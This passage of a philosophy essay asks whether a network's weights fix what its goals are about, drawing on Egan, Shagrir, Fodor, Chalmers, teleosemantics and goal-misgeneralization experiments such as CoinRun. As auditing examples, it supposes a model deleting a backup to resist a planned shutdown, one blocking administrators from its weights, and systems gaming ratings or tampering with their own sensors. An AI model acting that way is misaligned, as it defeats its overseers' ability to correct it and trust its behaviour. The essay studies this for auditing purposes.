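| One 2.5–5, one over 5 | 2.5–5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Both over 5 | 5–10 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

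With the cut-off at 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

Shagrir argues that a physical system can have several such structures at once, while a theory of a cognitive ability uses only the one behind the task it explains. He concludes, by eliminating the alternatives, that the content of the system's states determines which structure that is. He adapts an example from Martin Davies, in which a module called visex is part of a visual system and a physically identical one, audex, is part of the auditory system of some remote creatures. Neurons in visex might fire below 5 millivolts for one kind of light intensity and above 5 for another, while neurons in audex might divide sound intensities at 2.5 millivolts. Identical gates would then work as AND in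 one module and OR in the other. Davies thought that the change from light to sound was enough to change the computation, and Egan disagreed. Shagrir sides with Egan when both modules divide their range at the same point, because he thinks the computation depends on how the outside things sort into classes, regardless of whether they are lights or sounds.

One reply is that the gate computes a single function over three levels. If the levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the output is always the median of the two inputs and the number 1, wherever anyone puts the cut-off. Shagrir answers that scientists would still classify the mechanism by the two-valued function behind its task. He may be right about that, but the reply still saves the first premise, because a weight-derived account can use the exact numbers without a cut-off. But such an account can include the claim "this unit computes AND"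 only if something inside the network supplies the cut-off, such as a later unit with a sharp threshold.

A second version of the problem keeps the grouping of voltages fixed. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a commentary on Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir considers a gate whose output is high when either input is high. The gate controls an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. If high voltage stands for pressure, a high output means pressure on the left or the right, and OR explains how the arm moves. If low voltage stands for pressure, the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains the movement. Shagrir asks Egan what makes each function the right one in its setting. If the answer is what the voltages represent, then part of the mathematical theory depends on content about the world, which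 Egan regards as a gloss. Shagrir notes that other philosophers appeal instead to the gate's immediate causes and effects, or to facts about the environment that do not involve representation.

### Whether mathematical content is determinate

Facchin takes this point further in *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024). He imagines a device that adds whole numbers from 1 to 9. With its states grouped as before, he can also interpret it as combining US presidents by order of office, and nothing in the device makes the numerical interpretation more correct. The states that represent 7, 9 and their sum, 16, also represent Jackson, Harrison and Lincoln, the seventh, ninth and sixteenth presidents.

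Adding parts to a system never determines which symbol means true, because someone can swap the truth values throughout. Facchin illustrates this with a gate that handles two symbols, @ and #. It outputs @ only when both inputs are @, so it computes AND if @ means true and OR if @ means false. He then connects its output to an inverter, which swaps the two symbols. The combined device computes "not both" if @ means true and "neither" if @ means false. The inverter by itself computes negation under either reading, but this still does not determine which symbol means true.

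Facchin concludes that mathematical content fails the tests that led Egan to give up on finding a natural basis for worldly content. He also argues that her account is circular, since it says that a device computes a function because its states stand for numbers, and that they stand for numbers because the device computes the function. Egan has replied that mathematical content serves to describe the causal organisation behind an ability, so odd interpretations that explain nothing do not matter. Shagrir's arm is a harder case because both of its interpretations explain something. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan says there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors", and that assigning mathematical content also has a practical rationale.

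Facchin's objection is a bigger problem for Egan's theory than for the argument about goals. An account derived from the weights does not have to choose between numbers and presidents, or between sums modulo 113 and products of squares modulo 227. But if it leaves those choices open, the weights do not fully settle the mathematical content, and some of it must also come from outside, like the content about the world.

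### Face cells that compute the same function

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content about the world against Egan. Egan holds that content is part of a scientific explanation only if scientists use it to tell internal states apart and a natural relation fixes it, regardless of what researchers find convenient. Heemskerk accepts both requirements and argues that the content ascribed in one study of monkeys' brains meets them.

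In that study, Chang and Tsao (2017) investigated cells that respond to faces. They marked landmarks on 200 photographs of faces and reduced the variation among them to a list of 50 numbers for each face, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. A cell's response was close to a dot product, the sum obtained by multiplying each number in the face's list by the matching number in a fixed list for that cell, called its axis. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues that since both types compute a dot product, only their content distinguishes them.

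Egan could answer that a dot product with one fixed list is a different function from a dot product with another. In a simplified case where two shape numbers and two appearance numbers describe a face, a shape cell might have the axis (1, 2, 0, 0) and an appearance cell the axis (0, 0, 1, 2). For the face (3, 1, 4, 2), the shape cell gives 5 and the appearance cell gives 8. Heemskerk considers this reply and objects that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in an axis, because researchers find them by observing what the cell responds to.

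That is true of a monkey's brain, but in an artificial network the axis would be a row of weights, which anyone could read without showing the network a face. The reader would learn that one unit uses the first two inputs and the other uses the last two, but not that the first two inputs measure shape. Egan can therefore distinguish the cells mathematically, but Heemskerk is still right that the mathematics alone does not explain how they help a monkey recognise a face.

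To meet the second requirement, Heemskerk limits what a state can represent to what earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode. Experimenters often extract more information from a neuron than the rest of the brain can use, and he does not count the excess as part of the neuron's content. He imagines that faces became flat but each gave off a distinctive sound, and that the shape cells came to respond to the sound. The monkey would either fail to recognise faces or recognise them in a different way, so the change in content would affect the system.

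These limits rule out many candidates without appealing to anyone's interests, but they would not distinguish representing edges from representing shadows in Egan's twins. If the whole creatures are duplicates, they have the same detectors and decoding machinery and differ only in what is outside them. Heemskerk also accepts that some of the researchers' language is a gloss. Chang and Tsao gave "shape" a technical definition but left "face" as an ordinary word, so in his view their theory does not show that any of the cells represents a face.

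### Doing without goal content

Egan says that the mathematical theory gives a basis for "predicting and explaining the behavior of the device in any environment". This suggests a deflationary reply to the argument about goals. A network's weights and architecture fix its outputs, so an auditor could in principle calculate from them anything that could be predicted from knowing that the model aims at a user's approval. If the goal's content adds no predictions, the auditor can do without it, and it doesn't matter that the weights don't determine it.

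Egan's position is milder, since she thinks the gloss is useful. But she maintains that a theory can explain an ability without attributing content about the world to anything inside the system. A reader of her blog post objected that theorists must already be interpreting the internal states when they decide which correlations are relevant. She answered that they start from an ability described in terms of the world, such as catching prey, and that this does not make their explanation depend on representation. She had held the same position in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999).

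The arithmetic, however, predicts output numbers from input numbers. Suppose a model manages a server, and an auditor wants to know whether the model would delete a backup after receiving a message that engineers plan to shut it down. The auditor can calculate from the weights that a certain array of inputs gives the highest score to output position 4,117. But the auditor also needs to know which arrays such a message would produce and what the server does when the model selects that position. Egan would include these facts about the model's surroundings in a full explanation, but someone who has only the weights does not have them.

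Without interpreting a network's inputs, it is also impossible to distinguish a mistake from a bad goal. In *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989), Dietrich describes a telephone receiver that produces the sound of "goodbye" whenever it receives the signal for "hello". In terms of electrical signals and sound waves, this is just another regularity, and it counts as an error only for someone who has interpreted the signals as speech. Similarly, a model might delete a backup because it mistook the file for a duplicate, or because it aimed to prevent the engineers from restoring an earlier version. The output could be the same either way, but the developers would have to fix different things.

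Egan argues in her 2017 paper that the mathematical interpretation allows for some mistakes. For example, a drunk person's hand may overshoot a cup because the brain has miscalculated the difference vector. Facchin replies that miscalculating the square root of 75 would explain a failure to grasp a cup only if 75 were an estimate of something relevant, such as depth. The kind of error Egan describes also depends on a malfunction. A trained network running on working hardware always computes the function its weights define, so by that standard it never makes a mistake, even when it deletes the wrong file.

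The deflationary reply also leaves out generalisations that hold across networks with different weights. Facchin's example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture with high confidence after a change too small for people to notice. Other classifiers often give the altered picture the same wrong label, even though their weights and designs differ. He argues that the mathematical descriptions therefore do not explain the shared error, and that researchers explain it by citing features of the pictures that the networks pick up. He adds that these errors surprised people who already knew what function the classifiers computed. But the weights and the altered picture together determine the wrong label, so the surprise does not show that the mathematics left the errors open. Researchers lacked a description general enough to cover many classifiers at once. A developer who replaces one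 model with another needs that kind of description to ask whether the new model has the same goal.

Anyone who fully accepts Egan's view must also accept that naming a goal depends partly on the inquirer's purposes. In her reply to the blog reader, she allowed a theorist to choose among correlated things, such as a fly and a small dark moving thing, according to what needs explaining. A user's approval and a high rating may be correlated in the same way as long as every satisfied user gives a high rating. The choice between them matters in practice once a model can raise the rating without pleasing the user. The arithmetic would determine what the model did then, but an auditor could predict it only by thinking of that situation and finding the numbers it would produce.

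## Having a goal and what the goal is about

The argument's second premise is that attributing a goal to a system means naming an object or state of affairs that would satisfy it. This is open to doubt, because an engineer could apparently discover that a network has a goal by finding the part that steers its actions, without identifying what would satisfy the goal. A state plays the role of a goal if it steers action, combines with the system's beliefs and gives the system something to compare with the present situation. The weights might reveal that a state plays this role without revealing the goal's content.

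### How to recognise a goal

According to Abel and Ho, a goal steers an agent towards whatever is likely to achieve it, and combines with other goals and with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will begin to stretch after learning that stretching helps, although the goal is the same. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from desires, which may have no effect on behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational.

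Psychologists test for this flexibility to tell a goal from a habit. They might train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal, because a rat acting from habit would keep going there.

The same difference could show up in weights. Suppose a network controls a robot that must turn left or right in a maze. In one design, the weights give "left" the higher score whatever the input. In another, the network keeps a number for each arm of the maze, updates both as evidence comes in, and multiplies each by a third number, *g*. If *g* is 5 and the numbers are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, the scores are 4.5 and 0.5, so the robot goes left. If new evidence reverses the two numbers, it goes right, and if *g* falls to 0, it has no preference. An analyst who recovered this calculation from the weights could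 reasonably treat *g* as part of a goal and the other two numbers as beliefs about where something is, but that something could be water, cheese or the way out.

Simpler devices reveal even less. The heating neuron described earlier computes *h* = max(0, *s* − *r*), where *s* comes from the dial and *r* from the thermometer. An engineer could instead connect the thermometer to *s* and the dial to *r*, and let *h* run an air conditioner. If the room is at 80 degrees and the dial is at 70, *h* is 10, and the cooling continues until the room reaches 70. The weights are still +1 and −1, but the target now arrives on the input with the negative weight. The weights show that the device compares two numbers, but not which of them is the target. The dial's number is the target because of how the device is connected to the house, which lets it change the room's temperature but not turn the dial.

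A network that predicts the results of its own actions contains more of the loop. If it scores each prediction against a stored pattern and picks the action with the best score, the weights are enough to tell which number is the prediction and which is the pattern. So the second premise is too strong if it means that nobody can know a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is about. The premise is still right about attributing goal content, which is all the argument's conclusion mentions.

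### What a reward of 7 leaves out

Abel and Ho compare the rewards and values in reinforcement learning to syntax, the form of an expression as opposed to its meaning. An agent calculates values by adding up expected rewards. These numbers are the obvious place to look for the agent's goal, but neither a reward of 7 nor a value of 4.3 for some state of affairs means anything by itself.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences among outcomes and gambles are consistent in certain ways, they can be represented by numbers called utilities. These numbers are unique only up to a positive affine change, which multiplies them all by the same positive number and then adds the same amount to each. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have utilities 0, 6 and 10. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5, so the agent prefers B. Doubling every utility and adding 1 gives 1, 13 and 21, and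 the agent still prefers B to the coin toss, which is now worth 11. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps the outcomes in order but makes the coin toss, now worth 50, better than B. Positive affine changes preserve the fact that B lies six tenths of the way from A to C. An analyst might recover that fraction from a network's weights, and it would describe how strongly the network prefers one unnamed outcome to another.

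Rewards can differ by more than scale and still express the same goal. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours might reward herself for each day's improvement in her time. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, who showed that extra rewards must take a particular form to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. The runner must lose as much for slipping back as she gains for improving. If she earns 2 points for cutting her time from 50 minutes to 48 and loses nothing for returning to 50, she can collect points forever by alternating fast and slow days. An analyst who found the points for daily improvement might mistake them for the goal, although they were only meant to help with the marathon.

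Abel and Ho report a general theorem that some preferences cannot be expressed as rewards if each reward depends only on the latest experience. For example, suppose an agent visits two rooms in turn, presses a red or a green button in each, and behaves acceptably if it presses the same colour in both. Red earns *a* and green earns *b* in the first room, and red earns *c* and green earns *d* in the second. The two acceptable behaviours earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable behaviours cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. An auditor who searched such an agent for a table of rewards would miss its goal.

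For Abel and Ho, rewards get their meaning from preferences among policies, which are rules that pair each state with an action. Even these preferences stay the same when the states are relabelled. An agent may prefer the policy "in state 2, take action 1" whether state 2 is a cold room or an empty tank. An analyst can use Abel and Ho's semantics to get from numbers to an ordering of behaviour, but naming what would satisfy the goal is a further step.

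### A vehicle that turns towards lamps

In 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined vehicles whose sensors drive their motors directly. One has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and brighter light makes that wheel turn faster. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. Once the lamp is straight ahead, both sensors receive the same amount of light and the vehicle drives into it.

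The wiring shows that the vehicle approaches whatever raises its readings. If someone fits heat sensors instead, a radiator that produces the same readings will cause the same turn, and the vehicle will ignore a cool lamp. If the sensors measure darkness, defined as 1 minus the light intensity, the lamp on the left produces readings of 0.2 and 0.7. The left wheel then spins faster than the right, and the vehicle turns away from the lamp.

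In *Exercise 2*, Schöner (2023) asks students to work out what happens when sensor readings fall as the intensity rises and each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. The two reversals cancel, as the last row of this table shows for the lamp on the left.

| Sensors | Wiring | Readings (left, right) | Wheel speeds (left, right) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Crossed | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.8 | Towards the lamp |
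| Darkness | Crossed | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.2 | Away |
| Light | Same side | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3 | Away |
| Darkness | Same side | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.7 | Towards the lamp |

Even whether the vehicle approaches something depends on what its outputs do. If a mechanic swaps the plugs of the two motors, the vehicle avoids what it used to approach, although its weights have not changed. Someone who had only the weights, and did not know which output drove which wheel, could tell only that each output copies one input.

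The vehicle arguably has no goals, since it has no beliefs for a goal to combine with, and Braitenberg himself pointed out how tempting it is to describe such machines in psychological language. But a more capable vehicle would raise the same problem. If it kept a map of where its readings had been high and planned the shortest route back to the best place, it could change course when it learned that the best place had moved, as the flexible rat does. Whether its map showed lamps or radiators would still depend on its sensors.

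### How finely to describe the goal

An investigator who knows what the sensors measure still has to choose how to describe the system's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The same difficulty arises whenever one description of a goal adds a condition to another, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin rather than just winning it. In their parallel example for AI, a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights on a server might be resisting one administrator, all administrators, or any change to its weights.

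Some differences between the things a goal could be about affect the system's inputs. Cheddar and cream cheese look and smell different, and an artificial mouse's weights determine how it would respond to each. The weights are therefore better evidence than any sample of tests, provided that the analyst knows which input numbers cream cheese would produce. Other differences don't affect the inputs. If someone swaps the cheese for an exact copy while the mouse is not looking, the inputs stay the same, so the weights, internal responses and behaviour can't show whether the mouse was after the original piece or anything just like it.

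Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to do so show only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples support only a weaker conclusion. If a mouse always runs past water to get to cheese, several descriptions of its goal fit equally well, but "water" is not one of them.

Their examples of goals partly defined by surroundings include the mouse that is aware only of something yellow and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star, whom an astronomer corrects by telling her that she is going to Venus. A yellow ball would satisfy a mouse that wanted yellow things but not one that wanted cheese, so these are different goals, and an experimenter could test which one the mouse has. The astronaut, however, has one destination with two names. Her case better supports the claim that surroundings partly define goals, because if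 the bright light at dusk were a different planet, an astronaut with the same inner states would be flying to that planet instead.

A system may have a goal without anything inside it representing that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) on mice, whose brains encode their progress through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If a network worked like this, an investigator might never find a state that responded to the goal's object, even if every input were labelled. Under the second premise, naming the goal would still mean naming an object, but the evidence would have to come from how the network handled the task as a whole.

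### Checkmate and other formal goals

Checkmate is the same abstract pattern whether the pieces are ivory or pixels. If a network's goal concerns something formal like this, an account derived from its weights might seem enough to identify the goal.

Noughts and crosses is a simpler test. Suppose that the nine squares have these numbers:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

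The numbers 1 to 9 can be arranged on a noughts and crosses board so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. A network that plays noughts and crosses can therefore also play a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Whether the network's goal is three in a row or a total of 15 depends on how its inputs are encoded. The weights can show what the two goals have in common, which is completing one of eight sets of three positions before the opponent does.

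Chess is much less regular, so fewer games would fit the same weights. But the weights still don't determine how the network's output is used. Suppose a network gives each position a value between −1 and 1, and separate code chooses the move. With the same weights, the program plays for checkmate if the code picks the move with the highest value, and plays to lose if it picks the lowest, as a parent might prefer for a game against a child.

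A similar problem arises with a network that searches for proofs. In the projective geometry of the plane, every theorem remains a theorem when "point" and "line" change places. For instance, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. The same string of symbols can prove either theorem, depending on which symbol stands for points. One could avoid choosing between them by describing the goal as producing a string that a proof checker accepts. That goal is about symbols, but to attribute it to the network, one has to know that the outputs go to a checker and which of the checker's signals means acceptance.

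### Goals about the system's own states

A system trained with rewards might come to aim for a high number in its reward register, the piece of computer memory that holds the reward. Although the object of this goal is inside the machine, an analyst has to look outside the network to identify it, because the register normally belongs to the surrounding program. The register can influence the running network only through an input that carries its number, so the analyst has to know which input that is and what format the number is in. Eight binary ones, for example, mean 255 in one common format and −1 in another.

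If a network had a goal about one of its own activations, such as a high value in neuron 40, an analyst could come closer to identifying the goal's object from the weights than in any of the other cases. Neuron 40 has a definite place in the weights, and the analyst can pick it out without a token list or any knowledge of the sensors.

The weights do not show whether the goal is about neuron 40 or about something that neuron 40 stands for. The same ambiguity affects any device that works to change a reading. A thermostat brings both the room to 70 degrees and its reading *r* to 70, and in normal use it cannot do one without the other. But the two goals would lead to different behavior in a system that could hold a match under its own sensor. It would have a reason to use the match if it aimed at a high reading, but not if it aimed at a warm room. To work out from the weights what it would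 do, an analyst would have to know which inputs indicate a match within reach and which outputs would pick it up.

### Narrow content

Narrow content is the kind that duplicates such as Visua and Twin Visua would share. A goal could have this kind of content without an outside object, and the network's weights could determine it.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that mental states have narrow content, which doesn't depend on a thinker's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* presents his argument as starting from the premise that mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content. A thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic properties, which are the same in any surroundings. Ordinary content depends on surroundings, so the content that causes behaviour must be a different kind. Strength is offered as an example of a causal power. An astronaut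 who lifts 100 kilograms on the Moon is not stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth, because we compare strength in the same conditions. Tyler Burge objected that we usually identify powers relative to a normal environment, so a heart and an organ for pumping waste would differ in their powers even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. Fodor's argument still suits artificial networks, because the same weights and input numbers produce the same output whatever the numbers stand for.

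Fodor took narrow content to be a function from contexts to ordinary contents. In an example from Hilary Putnam, Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate lives on Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ, a different substance that seems just like water. Oscar's thoughts are about water and his twin's are about XYZ. The narrow content they share is a rule that gives water for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth. The crossed vehicle has a similar rule, which gives light for light sensors, heat for heat sensors and darkness for darkness sensors.

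Fodor acknowledged that nobody can express such a content in English, because English words already have ordinary contents. The rule also does not determine when a thought is true. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, the thought "Lake Superior is full of water" would be true for the twin and false for Oscar. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich quotes Fodor's admission that this is in a sense a "no content" account of narrow content. By 1995, Fodor no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

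Chalmers (2002) argues in *The Components of Content* that narrow content can have truth conditions of its own. He considers scenarios, each of which is a fully detailed way the world might be that reasoning alone can't rule out, centred on a particular individual and time. A thought's narrow content is how it divides these scenarios into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. The table applies this to Oscar's thought that there is water in his pool.

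| Lakes and oceans | Pool | Oscar's thought |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | True |
| XYZ | XYZ | True |
| XYZ | H₂O | False |

If Oscar learned that the lakes and oceans around him had always contained XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ and that a pool of H₂O contains something other than water. His twin and a duplicate of Oscar's brain in a vat should reach the same conclusions as Oscar about every scenario.

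Chalmers defines this content for beliefs, expectations and other thoughts that aim to represent the world. Extending it to goals is natural, since Oscar's wish for water in his pool would come true in the same scenarios as his thought that the pool contains water. But the method requires someone to describe each scenario in neutral terms that mean the same on both planets, and to establish what the thinker should conclude. For a language model, the description would be a series of tokens, and the analyst would need to know which words they stood for. The method does not apply to the vehicle, which cannot consider a hypothesis.

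Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne wrote a book-length attack on narrow content. In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they grant that it exists in a trivial sense, since one could assign the same content to every thought, but they doubt that any version is useful. Useful content should at least determine, together with the circumstances, whether a thought is true. The circumstances must include the thinker, because two duplicates in identical offices could both think "I am in room 250" when only one is. They must also include the time, because someone whose inner life repeated itself exactly could have the same thought once when it was true and again when it was false.

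Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical brain. He has two identical thoughts, "That is human", one about a person on one side of him and the other about a wax figure on the other side. Only the first is true, although both have the same thinker, time and narrow content, so these three together don't determine whether a thought is true. Adding the individual thought to the circumstances would solve the problem, but then every thought could have the same content, and the circumstances alone would determine which thoughts are true.

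*Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none refutes the view that content is internal. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, reply that the dispute is about whether internal facts determine content, and that internal facts need not be purely qualitative. The fact about which of Mirror Man's thoughts is in question could itself be internal.

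This reply works well for artificial networks. The crossed vehicle is a simple version of Mirror Man, because swapping its left and right sides leaves the weights unchanged. If its left sensor measured light and its right sensor measured heat, the two channels would carry information about different things, and no difference in the weights would explain why. But the file assigns each channel a number, so an engineer can state a separate rule for each.

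Weights can therefore determine a kind of narrow content. An auditor could use it to show that two networks would have the same goal as each other in any surroundings, or that one of them would raise a certain channel at the expense of everything else. But to get from narrow content to an actual goal, the auditor has to supply the context, which for the vehicle means what raises each channel and which wheel each output drives.

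Fodor's contexts also include the past. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth, his thoughts would at first still be about water, and he would mistake XYZ for it. If someone replaced the light sensors of a vehicle that had learned to seek light with heat sensors, the vehicle might be seeking heat, or it might still be seeking light and mistaking radiators for lamps. Its current weights and sensors would be the same either way.

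## What ties an internal state to an object

The argument's fourth premise is that finding out what an internal state responds to shows which object the state is about. The case of Egan's twins already showed that the experimenter also has to know what produces the input numbers. Even with that knowledge, it is hard to identify one object, because most states respond to several things. A smoke alarm goes off for burning curtains, shower steam and dust, but its owner takes it to be about fire. Choosing one object from the list of triggers requires an account of what makes a state about something.

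Philosophers have proposed three kinds of explanation for what ties an internal state to an object: the information the state carries, how the rest of the system uses it, and the process that selected it. This leaves aside theories that require relations among states to mirror relations among things.

### Carrying information

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p*, given the state, is 1, provided certain background conditions hold. Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more probable. A researcher who accepted either account would record a network's inputs and activations together and look for states that predict features of the input.

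AI researchers do this with probes, which are small, separate classifiers trained to predict some feature of the input from the network's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes predicted from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

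Under Dretske's definition, a state cannot misrepresent its object. If it sometimes occurs without *p*, the probability of *p* given the state is below 1, so the state does not carry the information that *p*. Dretske therefore tied content to a learning period. A state is about whatever it carried information about at the end of that period, even if it later occurs when that thing is absent. For a network, the obvious learning period is its training.

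Many things carry information about an object without representing it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They list three conditions that mainstream theories place on representation: the state carries information about the feature, it influences the system's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the system can get the feature wrong. An ordinary probe provides evidence only for the first condition.

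### Use by the rest of the system

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory starts from the parts of a system that use a state. When a honeybee dances, other bees fly in the direction the dance indicates, and they bring back nectar only if there is nectar there. On Millikan's account, this is why the dance is about the location of nectar. The signal does not have to be reliable. A beaver's tail slap can be about danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving for cover helps the other beavers only when there is danger.

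On this account, a researcher studying a network would ask what the later layers do with a state, and what has to be true for the result to count as a success. Researchers can answer the first question by intervening on the state. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues edited the activations that their probes had linked to a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. If the probes themselves had computed the board from a record of the moves, the edits should not have had this effect.

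Editing activations cannot show what counts as success for a network. For Othello-GPT, success meant predicting the next entry in a list of moves, which a researcher learns from the people who trained it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* groups together theories on which content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use or produce a representation. Systems normally get their functions from their history.

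### Selection and training

Dretske's later work made an internal state's function depend on its learning history. As Stich summarises it, when conditioning connects an internal state C to a movement M because C indicates some condition F, C acquires the function of indicating F. If a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on, the state that the light produces acquires the function of indicating the light, and it keeps that function even if a fault in the rat's brain triggers it in the dark.

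Karen Neander's version appeals to natural selection. Toads have perceptual states that fire at small, dark, moving objects, and toads with these states caught more flies. She concludes that the states represent such objects, since the toad's visual system evolved to respond to them. Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback can also give a state its function, which makes the idea easier to apply to machines. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is selection in the relevant sense. Mutations are random, while training changes weights in the direction that reduces error, but they do not think this difference matters because natural selection and training both provide a standard for telling normal performance from abnormal.

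Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also appeal to history. They describe an imaginary network, SmartCredit, that gives a bank customer, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 weighted connections, but these don't answer her question. It then explains that programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases to match the scores given by human credit assessors. With other training data, the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever propose that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this causal history.

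The same question arises for a network that detects stop signs. On a historical account, its output is about stop signs because people labelled photographs of stop signs and the training program adjusted the weights so that the output matched the labels. If the network responds to a red octagonal balloon and does not respond to a stop sign with stickers on it, someone who looked only at its responses could describe it as a perfect detector of an odd class of things that includes the balloon and excludes the sign, whereas someone who knew its history could say that it detects stop signs and has made two mistakes.

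### The frog and the fly

Natural selection does not always single out one description of what an internal state responds to. A state in a frog's brain makes it snap its tongue at any small dark thing that moves, including flies and airgun pellets. In the frog's pond, nearly all such things were flies, so frogs with this state ate well and had more offspring. We can truthfully say that evolution favoured the state because it responded to flies, to food, or to small dark moving things.

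The descriptions differ over the pellet. If the state is about flies, the frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. If it is about small dark moving things, the frog was right and merely unlucky. The three kinds of theory give different answers:

| What ties the state to its object | What a researcher would examine in a network | What the frog's state is about |
|---|---|---|
| The information it carries | Inputs and activations together | Flies, food and small dark moving things, as long as they coincide |
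| What has to be there for its use to succeed (Millikan) | Later layers, and what counts as success | Food |
| What selection made it respond to (Neander) | Training history, and the features that drive the state | Small dark moving things |

Dretske faced the same problem with bacteria that contain tiny magnets (recounted in Feser 2010). The magnets pull the bacteria towards deeper water, which has little of the oxygen that harms them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim the wrong way. This counts as an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske acknowledged that biological function is indeterminate in this way.

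Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists attempts by more than a dozen of them, argues that the existing solutions fail and offers another. The failures matter for the fourth premise because they don't come from a lack of data about the frog. Biologists can show it flies, pellets and moving dots and record exactly what triggers the state. They can rule out that the state responds only to flies, but whether a response to a pellet is an error depends on which theory of content is right.

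### The coin at the end of the level

Game-playing agents from the early 2020s provide an artificial counterpart. They are far smaller than today's systems but remain useful because the experimenters controlled everything in the games. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

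*CoinRun* (2023) reports a later rerun in which a standard agent collected the misplaced coin along the way in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The success rate alone would have been very misleading about what the agent was doing.

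An agent that runs past a misplaced coin could be aiming to run right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these aims by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time.

| Level | An agent that aims for the coin | An agent that aims for the wall | An agent that aims to go right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
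| Coin elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| Permeable end wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through the wall |

One part of the same network, the "critic", tracked the wall more closely. In agents of this type, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the program uses it during training to improve the "actor", which chooses moves. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the agent went through the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached it. An investigator who took the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

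In a second game, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. In a third game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned to look for yellow.

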